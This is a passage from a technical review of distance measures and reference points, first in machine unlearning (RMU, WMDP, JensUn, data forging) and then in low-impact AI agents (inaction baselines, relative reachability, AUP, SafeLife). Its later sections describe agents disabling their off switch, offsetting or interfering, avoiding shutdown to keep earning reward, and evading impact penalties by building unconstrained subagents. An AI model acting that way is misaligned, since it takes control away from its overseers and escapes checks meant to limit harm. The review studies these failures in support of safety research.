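The definition does not specify Dist. The simplest candidate is the Euclidean distance between the two models' weights. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) calls this verification error and recommends it because it limits many other measures. A model's outputs vary continuously with its weights, so as the verification error shrinks to zero, the outputs on any fixed dataset converge too. But computing it requires the retrained model, which would make unlearning unnecessary, so Thudi, Deza and colleagues derive an estimate that needs no retraining. The estimate grows with the number of training steps, how far the weights moved during training and the sharpness of the loss, so they also penalise this movement during training to make later unlearning easier.

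A second option is to compare outputs, for example with a KL divergence. This ignores weight differences that don't affect behaviour, but it covers only the tested inputs. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for evaluating unlearning in image models, reports distances between each layer's weights, final-layer activations, predicted probabilities and losses. These distances may rank two methods differently.

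The third option borrows from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. For every set S of possible models, it requires

```
P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ
```

and the same with the two models exchanged. Anything computed from the models, including their answers, inherits the guarantee. It is more sensitive than KL to rare events. Suppose a retrained model would print a certain phone number once in a million answers, and the unlearned model prints it once in a thousand. The KL divergence for this event is below 0.01 in either direction. With δ = 0, however, ε must be at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000. For someone whose number is at stake, the second measure is clearly more useful.

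Such guarantees usually have to hold for the worst possible record, which reduces the model's accuracy. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues instead bound the divergence from retraining separately for each record, using Rényi divergence, a family of measures that runs from KL divergence to the worst-case ratio of probabilities. An ordinary record that barely affected training then needs less correction than an unusual one, so the model can keep more of its performance.

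### Why close weights do not prove deletion

Two models can behave identically and still be far apart in their weights. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, the first with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and the second with weights of 3 and 4. Swapping the units changes the list of weights from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (3, 4, 1, 2), a Euclidean distance of 4, but every output stays the same. *Unrolling SGD* uses this kind of permutation to show that equal outputs do not imply equal weights.

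The paper also tested whether weight distance predicts a privacy risk. For 27 sets of three image classifiers (original, unlearned and retrained), it estimated how confidently an attacker could tell that the unlearned model had trained on the deleted image. If weight distance were a good guide, this risk would rise with it. The correlations were −0.29 on one dataset and −0.02 on another. The experiment covered only one unlearning method, but its results don't support using weight distance to measure privacy.

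Even a distance of zero doesn't establish that deletion took place. Training with and without a record can sometimes lead to the same weights, so a company could claim to have unlearned the record without changing anything. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this by comparing a trained model to a Lego castle built with borrowed bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants a brick back, the builder can hand over a spare and leave the castle alone.

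They conclude that unlearning is a property of a procedure, and that inspecting the resulting weights cannot confirm it. For example, suppose training with a record produces model A nine times in ten and model B otherwise, while training without it reverses those odds. A company that holds A can truthfully say that A might have arisen without the record. But if the company always keeps its current model, it ends up with A nine times in ten, while exact unlearning requires A only once in ten.

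The company could also try to forge the evidence. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a small batch of examples, so a forger can look for a different batch, without the deleted record, that gives nearly the same average. Replacing the batches in the training log would make the old model look retrained. But Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries leave errors often several orders of magnitude above normal numerical noise, which an auditor could detect. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that suitable replacement data are vanishingly rare unless someone engineers them. Both results assume that the auditor can check a log of the training run, so neither makes it possible to prove deletion from the final weights.

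### Staying close to the original model

The reasons for measuring distance from the original model are mostly practical. Anyone can run that model on new inputs, and its developer has already tested it and wants to keep most of its behaviour. Nobody knows exactly how a retrained model would behave, and it might be worse at things that users rely on.

Methods of this kind generally minimise a sum, which *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) writes as a forget loss plus a retain loss. The forget loss makes the model worse at the forget set, or moves it towards some substitute behaviour. The retain loss is the distance measure. These are the most common choices, each averaged over the retain set:

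```
cross-entropy:         −log p_new(correct answer)
KL to the original:    KL(p_new ‖ p_original)
activation distance:   ‖h_new − h_original‖²
```

*SEPS* (2025) describes the first two. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the recorded answer, not on the original model, so the rest of the distribution can change freely. If the original model gave three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first is correct, then changing them to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 leaves the cross-entropy unchanged but gives a KL divergence of 0.22. Raising 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the cross-entropy but increases the KL divergence from the original model. Minimising cross-entropy on all the retained data would amount to retraining, so in principle this term moves the model towards the retrained one.

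The KL term constrains the model's whole output distribution on the retain set, but not its internal activations or its outputs on other inputs. Because it is the reverse KL, it also penalises the loss of some variety fairly lightly. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes a less common alternative that penalises squared differences in log-probability. This penalises changes in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily. If a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the squared difference is about 48.

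The activation distance belongs to RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a widely used method for removing hazardous knowledge. Its full objective, at one chosen layer, is

```
average of ‖h_new − c·u‖² on the forget set  +  α · average of ‖h_new − h_original‖² on the retain set
```

Here u is a random direction of length 1, c sets how far the activations should move along it, and α sets the weight of the retain term. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, the first term moves the activations for every forget-set token to the same random point. There is no reason to expect a retrained model's activations to be there, so RMU measures distance from the original model on the retain set but does not imitate retraining on the forget set.

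*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU. The paper's first version used a similar method with the same retain term but a different target. It moved activations along the difference between the prompts "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject. That method changed only the chosen layer and the two before it, so if the activations at that layer stay the same on some text, the later layers receive the same input and produce the same predictions. The retain term, which compares activations, is therefore stricter than KL on the retain set. But it gives every direction equal weight, as ordinary steering does, so it also penalises changes that would not affect any prediction.

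None of these terms restricts the model on text that differs from the retain set. The WMDP researchers collected retain sets on biology and cybersecurity, but found that unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text, because training on closely related text restored the hazardous knowledge. The Wikipedia text therefore gave little direct protection to knowledge of harmless biology.

### Where the two reference points meet

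A linear model with two weights shows how the two references can conflict. It is trained by least squares on three examples. The inputs (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a target of 0, and the input (1, 1) has a target of 1. The resulting weights are (0.32, 0.04). The model then has to unlearn the third example. Retraining on the other two gives weights of (0, 0).

The original and retrained models give different outputs even on the retained inputs. The original gives 0.43 and 0.21, because the third example pulled those outputs upwards, while the retrained model gives 0 for both. Requiring an exact match with the original model on the retain set would preserve this influence. In fact, it would rule out any change to the model, because the outputs on those two inputs determine both weights.

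Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, show that a developer can still reach the retrained model while measuring from the original. Their method raises the error on the forget set and adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights w₀:

```
minimise (w − w₀)ᵀ A (w − w₀) − (error on the forget set)
```

where A is the second-moment matrix of all the training inputs, multiplied by their number. With squared error, this is the same as retraining. Because w₀ minimises the total error, moving to w raises the total by exactly (w − w₀)ᵀA(w − w₀). Subtracting the error on the forget set leaves the error on the retained data plus a constant, and minimising that is what retraining does.

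The result depends on using the right weighted norm. In the table, the Euclidean version has a multiplier chosen to give the correct output on the forgotten input. GradDiff, a common method for language models, raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set, without penalizing movement away from the original weights.

| Model | Weights | Output on the forgotten input | Outputs on the retained inputs |
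|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.32, 0.04) | 0.36 | 0.43 and 0.21 |
| Retrained | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Weighted distance from the original | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Euclidean distance from the original | (0.14, −0.14) | 0 | −0.29 and 0.57 |
| GradDiff, all examples weighted equally | (−1.13, −0.13) | −1.25 | −1.5 and −0.75 |

The Euclidean version can't reach the retrained model with any multiplier, because it only moves the weights along (1, 1). GradDiff overshoots, making the model worse on the forgotten example than a model never trained on it. Weighting the retained examples ten times as heavily reduces the overshoot, giving an output of −0.06.

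Computing A in full requires all the retained data, which a developer may no longer have. Xie and colleagues estimate it from a sample, which adds an error proportional to the fraction of data being forgotten and to how much the forgotten data differ from the rest. They prove that, up to a constant factor, no method with the same information can do better in the worst case. The exact equivalence holds only for squared error, so for a language model, whose loss is not quadratic, the same objective would only approximate retraining. Minimizing distance from the original model can still lead to the retrained model if the distance weights directions by how strongly they are represented in the training data.

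### Changing the divergence

Other researchers keep the reference point and change the divergence. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It is symmetric and never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69). The paper's method, JensUn, uses it both to bring the model's answers on the forget set close to "No idea" and to keep its predictions on the retain set close to the original model's.

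Their main argument concerns the first steps of training. At the start, the model matches the original exactly, so the retain term has a gradient of zero. If the model gives the first word of "No idea" a probability q, the sizes of the forget term's gradient are

```
KL:               2(1 − q)
Jensen–Shannon:   q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q)
```

With q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. Under KL, the forget term therefore makes large changes before the retain term has any effect. In the experiments, the KL version lost general ability early and never recovered it, while with Jensen–Shannon the two gradients stayed balanced and performance remained stable.

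Singh and colleagues also tested forgetting more strictly than usual. They asked each question in 15 paraphrases, with and without other questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. This raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models on the forget set by up to 43% compared with asking each question once. On a set of lesser-known facts, JensUn reduced Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy to 0% on this test, and it kept the quality of the model's answers to ordinary requests closer to the original's than competing methods did.

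This is good evidence for the method, but it is little help in deciding how best to measure distance from the original model. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is approximately a quarter of the KL divergence, so replacing KL with it on the retain set mostly rescales the penalty. The replacement makes a larger difference in the forget term, where the model starts far from its target. A retrained model would often guess instead of saying "No idea", so a score of 0% does not show that JensUn's models are close to retrained ones.

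Image generators allow a more direct comparison of divergences. Many unlearning methods for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, make the model treat an unwanted prompt like a harmless substitute, as UCE does. They minimise the squared difference d between the model's outputs for the two prompts, which is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between two bell curves. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (Novello, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) extends this to any f-divergence. Every f-divergence is zero when the outputs match, so they all share the same ideal solution, but their gradients differ. The squared Hellinger distance multiplies the usual gradient by e⁻ᵈ, and chi-squared multiplies it by eᵈ. These factors are 0.90 and 1.11 at d = 0.1, and 0.05 and 20 at d = 3.

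The Hellinger loss gives little weight to examples that are far from their targets, while chi-squared gives them the most. If the model can't match every target, this can change the result of training as well as its speed. Suppose a single number has to match a target of 0 on two examples and 3 on a third. Minimizing squared error gives the average, 1. Minimizing the Hellinger loss gives almost exactly 0, so the third example has almost no effect, and minimizing chi-squared gives about 1.4. Novello and colleagues report that Hellinger consistently did better than squared error at removing artistic styles, objects and nudity.

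The results are less clear in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without pooling their data. In *f-fum*, Karimian, Bagheri and colleagues (2026) kept a KL penalty on the retain set and tried KL, Jensen–Shannon and chi-squared as the divergence to increase on the forget set. The choice of divergence changed the balance between forgetting and accuracy, but the results were mixed across settings. Their method needed up to eight times fewer rounds of communication than full retraining.

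The two divergences that did best, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, are bounded, so a few extreme examples can't dominate training. That may be a good reason to prefer them for the forget term, but none of the three studies shows that one divergence is generally best for deciding what to preserve.

### Hazardous knowledge

Reference points are most disputed for hazardous knowledge. WMDP has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that are close to dangerous topics but not dangerous themselves. The goal is to lower a model's score on these questions while preserving its general abilities. For the forget data, the researchers collected relevant research papers and passages from software repositories as samples of a subject. They want the model to lose the whole subject, including material not in the samples.

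Yoon and colleagues argue that this is not unlearning, because the goal doesn't correspond to any definite part of the training data, so there is no retrained model to compare with. Somebody has to decide what the model should not know, which for bomb-making could mean only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry. Yoon and colleagues would call the task capability suppression. They class RMU as obfuscation because it makes a model unreliable on certain inputs without matching what a retrained model would do.

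Defenders of the wider usage reply that the goal is to prevent access to dangerous information, whatever the method is called. Yoon and colleagues agree that such goals are valuable and that controlling outputs is often enough, but they want researchers to state which guarantee they offer. Xie and colleagues similarly distinguish protecting privacy, where the resulting model should be indistinguishable from a retrained one, from removing harmful or biased material, where it need not be.

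For hazardous knowledge, a retrained model would often be the wrong target even if someone could afford to produce it. If a developer removed a thousand virology papers and trained again, the new model might learn the same methods from textbooks. An unlearned model that kept this knowledge would then meet the formal definition of success, though a biosecurity team would call it a failure. A model the team would prefer could also fail the definition because it kept harmless biology learned from the same papers.

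Removing a capability is therefore a legitimate goal, but distance from the original model on a retain set measures only what the method preserved, not whether the capability is gone. Yoon and colleagues recommend testing for removal separately, using paraphrased and adversarial questions as well as further training, because relearning can restore knowledge that a model has only stopped showing. They would also accept qualified names, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", provided that only the first implies a comparison with retraining.

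## Low-impact agents preserve what can still be reached

The techniques so far compare a changed model with another version of it. But an agent can do damage without its model changing. If a cleaning robot knocks over a vase, its weights are the same afterwards, so no distance between models can measure the damage. Designers who want few side effects therefore need a distance between states of the world.

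*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes a case for penalising change in general instead of listing every kind of damage. People's surroundings already suit them fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. Different tasks also share many side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one penalty could serve both.

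### A world in which the AI stays off

Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a penalty that would make even a very powerful AI safe with a goal as crude as making paperclips. They give the AI the utility

```
U = u − μR
```

where u scores the goal, R measures impact and μ sets how much impact matters. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that no amount of success can pay for an enormous impact.

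As mentioned earlier, they measure from a world in which the AI's start signal never arrives, using a huge number of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka. They sort each variable's values into bins, and treat two worlds as the same if all their variables fall into the same bins. If V is one combination of bins, the penalty is

```
R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI off)|
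```

The formula compares probabilities because trivial acts can have large consequences. Suppose the AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter whose vote decides an election. The breakfast may change who wins, but nobody could have predicted which way, so the probability of each result hardly changes and R stays small. An AI that rigged the election would change those probabilities a lot.

Taken literally, the formula misses large effects when there are many variables. Suppose there are 1,000 variables, each as unpredictable as a coin toss, so every combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. An AI that takes complete control of one variable doubles the probability of half the combinations and rules out the rest. Each probability changes by only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so R is practically zero. Total variation, which is half the sum of all the changes, would be 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein do say that softer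 versions of the maximum could also work.

They also suggest measuring how much turning the AI on changes the expected value of any utility function in a large set, or how much future evidence an ideal reasoner would need to detect that it had been on. In each case the AI has to estimate R for the whole world. Later researchers used worlds small enough to compute the penalty exactly.

### Three reference points

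Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty as a deviation d(s; s′) between the current state s and a reference state s′. Researchers on low-impact agents call the reference point a baseline, and they mostly choose among three:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then.
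- The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only.

Suppose a robot takes a vase off a conveyor belt, saving it from falling off the end and breaking. A few steps later, the vase is still on the belt in the starting-state baseline and broken in the inaction baseline. In the stepwise baseline, it is safely off the belt, because that baseline includes the robot's earlier actions.

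### Three measures of deviation

The simplest measure counts the features that differ between s and s′. The main alternatives use reachability, which runs from 0 to 1. Let reach(s, x) be the reachability of state x from state s, and let V_i(s) be the most reward the agent could earn on goal i starting from s.

```
unreachability:         1 − reach(s, s′)
relative reachability:  average over all states x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)
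attainable utility:     average over goals i of |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|
```

Unreachability depends only on how hard it is to get back to the reference state. Relative reachability averages the loss of access over all states. Attainable utility replaces states with goals and counts gains as well as losses. If there is one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it, attainable utility differs from relative reachability only in counting gains.

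A small example shows how the measures differ. A robot can be on the left or right side of a room, and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. From either side, the robot can cross the room or break the vase in one step, but it cannot mend the vase. It starts on the left with the vase intact, and this starting state is the reference point.

| Measure | Crossing the room | Breaking the vase |
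|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 1 | 1 |
| Unreachability, no discounting | 0 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, no discounting | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unreachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability, γ = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.48 |

Counting features gives breaking the vase and crossing the room the same score. Without discounting, relative reachability gives breaking the vase a penalty of 0.5 because the robot can no longer reach two of the four states. Crossing the room has no penalty because the robot can cross back. With discounting, it has a small penalty for the time needed to cross back.

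Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned attainable utility into a training method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent's reward for action a in state s becomes

```
R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)| / Σ Q_i(s, nothing)
```

where Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i after taking that action. If doing nothing leaves two goals worth 10 and 5, and an action leaves them worth 4 and 7, the penalty is (6 + 2)/15, or 0.53 times λ. The division is there because the units of reward are arbitrary.

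The argument for AUP is that designers often specify the wrong goal and want to be able to correct it later. A factory robot that breaks expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues therefore chose the auxiliary goals at random, and in one gridworld five of them were enough to prevent the side effect. (Whether random goals are neutral about values is a separate question.)

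### Three bad incentives

A poor choice of reference point or measure can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe three ways this happens, all of which can occur in the vase example.

Interference means stopping events that the agent did not cause. Suppose the vase is replaced with an egg that a cook is about to crack, and the robot is penalized using undiscounted relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline. If the robot does nothing, the cook cracks the egg and the robot receives a penalty of 0.5 at every later step. It can avoid this penalty by taking the egg away. Under the inaction baseline, the cook cracks the egg in the reference world too, so the robot receives no penalty for doing nothing and gains nothing by interfering.

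Offsetting means undoing the task after collecting the reward. Suppose the robot earns a reward for rescuing the vase from the belt, and the reference point is inaction, where the vase breaks. With γ = 0.9, the reachabilities of the two broken-vase states are 1 and 0.9 from the reference state, but 0.9 and 0.81 from a state with the vase intact. The relative reachability penalty is therefore (0.1 + 0.09)/4, or about 0.05, at every step while the vase is intact. The robot can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes the rescue only once, when the robot earns the reward.

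Magnitude insensitivity means that the penalty is no larger for a large disaster than for a small one. Unreachability is 1 whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred, since it cannot return to the starting state in either case. Once its task requires something irreversible, the penalty gives the robot no reason to avoid further damage.

Relative reachability does better, but its penalty also levels off. In a room with many vases, each one the robot breaks halves the number of states it can reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001. The increments shrink because the measure counts every combination of intact and broken vases as a separate state and weights all states equally. Attainable utility with one goal per vase would penalize each breakage equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states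 differently, perhaps using human feedback.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination in small gridworlds. In the interference test, the agent could take a customer's sushi off a belt, and in the offsetting test it could put a rescued vase back. In the magnitude test, a box blocked the way to a goal. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it could be moved again.

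| Reference point | Measure | Interference | Offsetting | Magnitude insensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | No | No | Yes |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Yes | No | No |
| Inaction | Unreachability | No | Only with discounting | Yes |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | No | Yes, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | No |
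| Inaction | Attainable utility | No | Yes, but less often when counting only losses | No |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | No | No | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | No | No | No |

Unreachability measured from the starting state passed the sushi test only by accident. The agent could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was constant and had no effect. The close match between the results and the theory is reassuring but not surprising, because the researchers designed each world to expose one problem. They also gave the agents a perfect simulator of what would happen if they did nothing, and tuned the penalty's weight in each world for the best true performance.

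Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five gridworlds. AUP with the stepwise baseline passed all five. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone. With the inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back. When it counted only losses, it disabled its own off switch.

The main reason to penalise gains in what an agent can attain is that a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases what it can attain. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but they point out that penalising gains also hinders desirable changes.

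The first published form of relative reachability, which used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, failed the vase and off-switch tests. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with AUP's baseline and absolute differences. The experiments therefore support those two choices more than they support measuring goals instead of states.

### A larger world

Relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside tiny worlds. A world with a billion states has 10¹⁸ pairs. SafeLife is a game of this size based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game as a test of side effects and described both relative reachability and AUP as needing more research before they could be used in such worlds.

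Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP with a single auxiliary goal. They let an agent explore at random, trained a network to compress the agent's observations into one number, and used that number as the goal. In the experiments, agents earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. The paper compared AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a naive penalty that roughly counts the cells that differ from the starting state. The side-effect score measured how far patterns of green cells ended up from where they would have been without interference.

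| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's reward, relative to no penalty | Naive penalty, relative to AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar | Far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

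In the first three tasks the world is static, so the naive penalty, which counts changed cells, nearly matches the scoring rule and was bound to score well on side effects. In the fourth, cells appear whatever the agent does, and the naive penalty penalizes the agent for them too. The naive penalty differs from AUP in both its reference point and its measure, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. It is still good evidence that AUP can work in a large, changing world, although the researchers tested the agents only on the levels used in training. A much heavier penalty made the agent stop moving.

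### Future tasks

Relative reachability and AUP began as intuitions about what a side effect is. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) derive a similar measure from the assumption that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, it can't later be asked to put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for how well it could do a second task, which is to reach a randomly chosen goal state.

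On its own, this reward encourages interference. Suppose a world moves permanently from state A to state B unless the agent holds it at A. The agent gains by holding it there, because it can reach B from A later but can never return to A from B. With γ = 0.99, this incentive disappears only if a future task is at least a hundred times as likely to require B as A.

The paper's fix is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing so far, and to reward a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers, which equals min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). In a world without chance, the relative reachability penalty for the same state is γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). The agent has no control over γⁿ′, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising the penalty. The paper also proves that in such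 a world no policy earns more of this extra reward than doing nothing, which rules out interference.

The table shows the average number of bad behaviours per episode. The vase here stands on the shortest path to the goal, and the coin worlds have two or three boxes that the agent can push into places it can't retrieve them from. "Reversibility" is a reward for being able to return to the start.

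| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no imaginary agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with imaginary agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes, so it works only in very small worlds. The neural network could handle three boxes, but it left about a third of the side effects in place.

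### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it breaks, it would also have broken had the robot done nothing since the previous step, so the robot is never penalized. The usual remedy is to simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the reference state and compare the results. Krakovna and colleagues give the comparison k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. If the vase breaks after two steps and γ = 0.9, the weights from k = 2 onward sum to γ² = 0.81, so the undiscounted loss of 0.5 counts for about 0.41 when the robot puts the vase down.

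This works only if the robot has no reason to act between the cause and the effect. In an example from the future-tasks paper, a robot has to open the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind blow over a vase inside. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. Once outside, it could save the vase by closing the door, but that would not remove the penalty, and leaving the door open would not add to it. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) makes the same point about a car. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means continuing towards a pedestrian, so the stepwise baseline gives it no incentive to brake.

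The inaction baseline would give the robot a reason to close the door, since the vase would be intact if the robot had stayed at home. But it would also give the belt robot a reason to put its rescued vase back on the belt. Both robots would be offsetting an effect of their actions, but only the belt robot would be undoing its task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, so that putting the vase back would lose reward.

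Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to this: a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh real side effects, some tasks have no finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being shut down. Vika's alternative for tasks with occasional rewards is to restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns one. That would handle both the door and the belt, but only if rewards arrive at the right moments.

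### What doing nothing means

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible default. This is true for a cleaning robot, but a car on a winding road would crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving such a car would not be penalized for spilling coffee, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash if the agent had done nothing. Following the road would be a better default, but it is hard to define without reference to the task. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy as the default, so that AUP would improve on it.

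One defence of the inaction baseline is that it doesn't have to be safe, because its purpose is to filter out events the agent did not cause. If something bad happens while the agent does nothing, the agent's actions are not to blame. This answers the complaint about blame, but not the one about coffee, where the baseline hides damage the agent did cause.

Random events create another difficulty. Suppose that one time in ten a person walks in and knocks over the vase. The agent should not interfere when that happens, and should not break the vase the other nine times. The agent can't tell from an average over both possibilities which case it is in. The reference world needs the same random events as the real one, which a simulator can provide by reusing its random seed. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to do this outside a simulator.

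In a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything. Lindner and colleagues argue that a heavy penalty on impact therefore stops the agent from acting, while a light one fails to prevent real damage. The problem gets worse as agents get better at predicting consequences. Measuring impact with coarse variables helps, but small disturbances can still grow into weather differences that show up in those variables.

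### Building another agent

An agent could also satisfy the penalty by giving the work to a machine that the penalty does not cover. Armstrong works through this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent incurs no penalty for doing nothing, because its action and the reference action are the same. So it can build a second robot, switch it on and then stay still permanently. The agent programs the robot to wait two turns before acting, so switching it on leaves the agent's own attainable utility unchanged at that moment, and the robot is then free to do anything.

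Comparing simulated futures helps only if the simulation follows what the agent really does. Otherwise, a robot built by the agent can behave well whenever the agent follows the simulated policy and act without constraint at other times. If the simulated policy is to do nothing and the agent really is doing nothing, the robot cannot tell the simulated case from the real one, so it remains somewhat constrained.

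The inaction baseline is harder to evade. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to press a red button, the agent starts eight squares away, and γ = 0.9. Its attainable utility is then 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If it walks to the square next to the button, its attainable utility rises to 0.9 and the penalty is 0.47. If a robot that ignores the agent's orders walks there instead, the agent's attainable utility stays at 0.43 and there is no penalty. But the robot still can't press the button without changing the agent's attainable utility, which would be penalized. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining the power to press the button, but here it only stops the button from being pressed.

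According to Armstrong, the weakness arises because attainable utility depends on what the agent itself could do, so the agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own options. This is harder when the penalty is for losing abilities, because the agent must then keep the robot under its control. Measures of the world's own variables, such as the coarse-grained comparison, are less vulnerable if the reference point is inaction, but that reference point brings back offsetting. The objection applies only to agents clever enough to design such a robot, so it is more serious for very capable systems than for today's gridworld agents.

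### Tasks that need large effects

A strict penalty may also prevent the agent from doing anything useful. This can happen with AUP when reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can attain nothing afterwards, so every auxiliary value falls to zero. The total change in these values then equals the quantity that AUP divides by, so the penalty is exactly λ. With a task reward of 1, finishing earns 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues see this as an advantage because designers can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does its job.

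Lowering λ works if the side effects are larger than the effects the task requires. If the task is to cure a disease, a penalty small enough to allow the cure might also allow a lot of damage. Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting the intended effect, since designers usually know much more about the result they want than about everything that might go wrong. This seems right for well-defined results, but someone still has to decide which consequences belong to the result. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes, but AUP penalizes beneficial changes as well as harmful ones.

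### Agents built on language models

Few of these measures have moved beyond small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) attributes this to their need for observable states, which an agent on the open internet doesn't have. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, concluded that researchers still had trouble even defining low impact.

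Recent work on language-model agents mostly focuses on whether someone could undo an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes: those that change nothing, have an exact inverse, can be compensated for at a cost, or are permanent. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls from 0 to 1. A call with an exact inverse gets full weight, one that needs compensation gets less, and one that irreversibly uses something up gets 0. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also defines reversibility classes and cites relative reachability as earlier work.

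These methods resemble the unreachability measure but use human judgement instead of a calculation over states. This makes them practical, because an engineer can label a delete command as irreversible without listing every state of a company's files. They may also share the unreachability measure's weakness, since POLAR scores any single irreversible call 0 however much it destroys, though it also adds up losses over a sequence of calls.

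None of these three systems computes relative reachability or attainable utility. The closest descendant is the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces attainable utilities with scores from overseers, such as smaller models.

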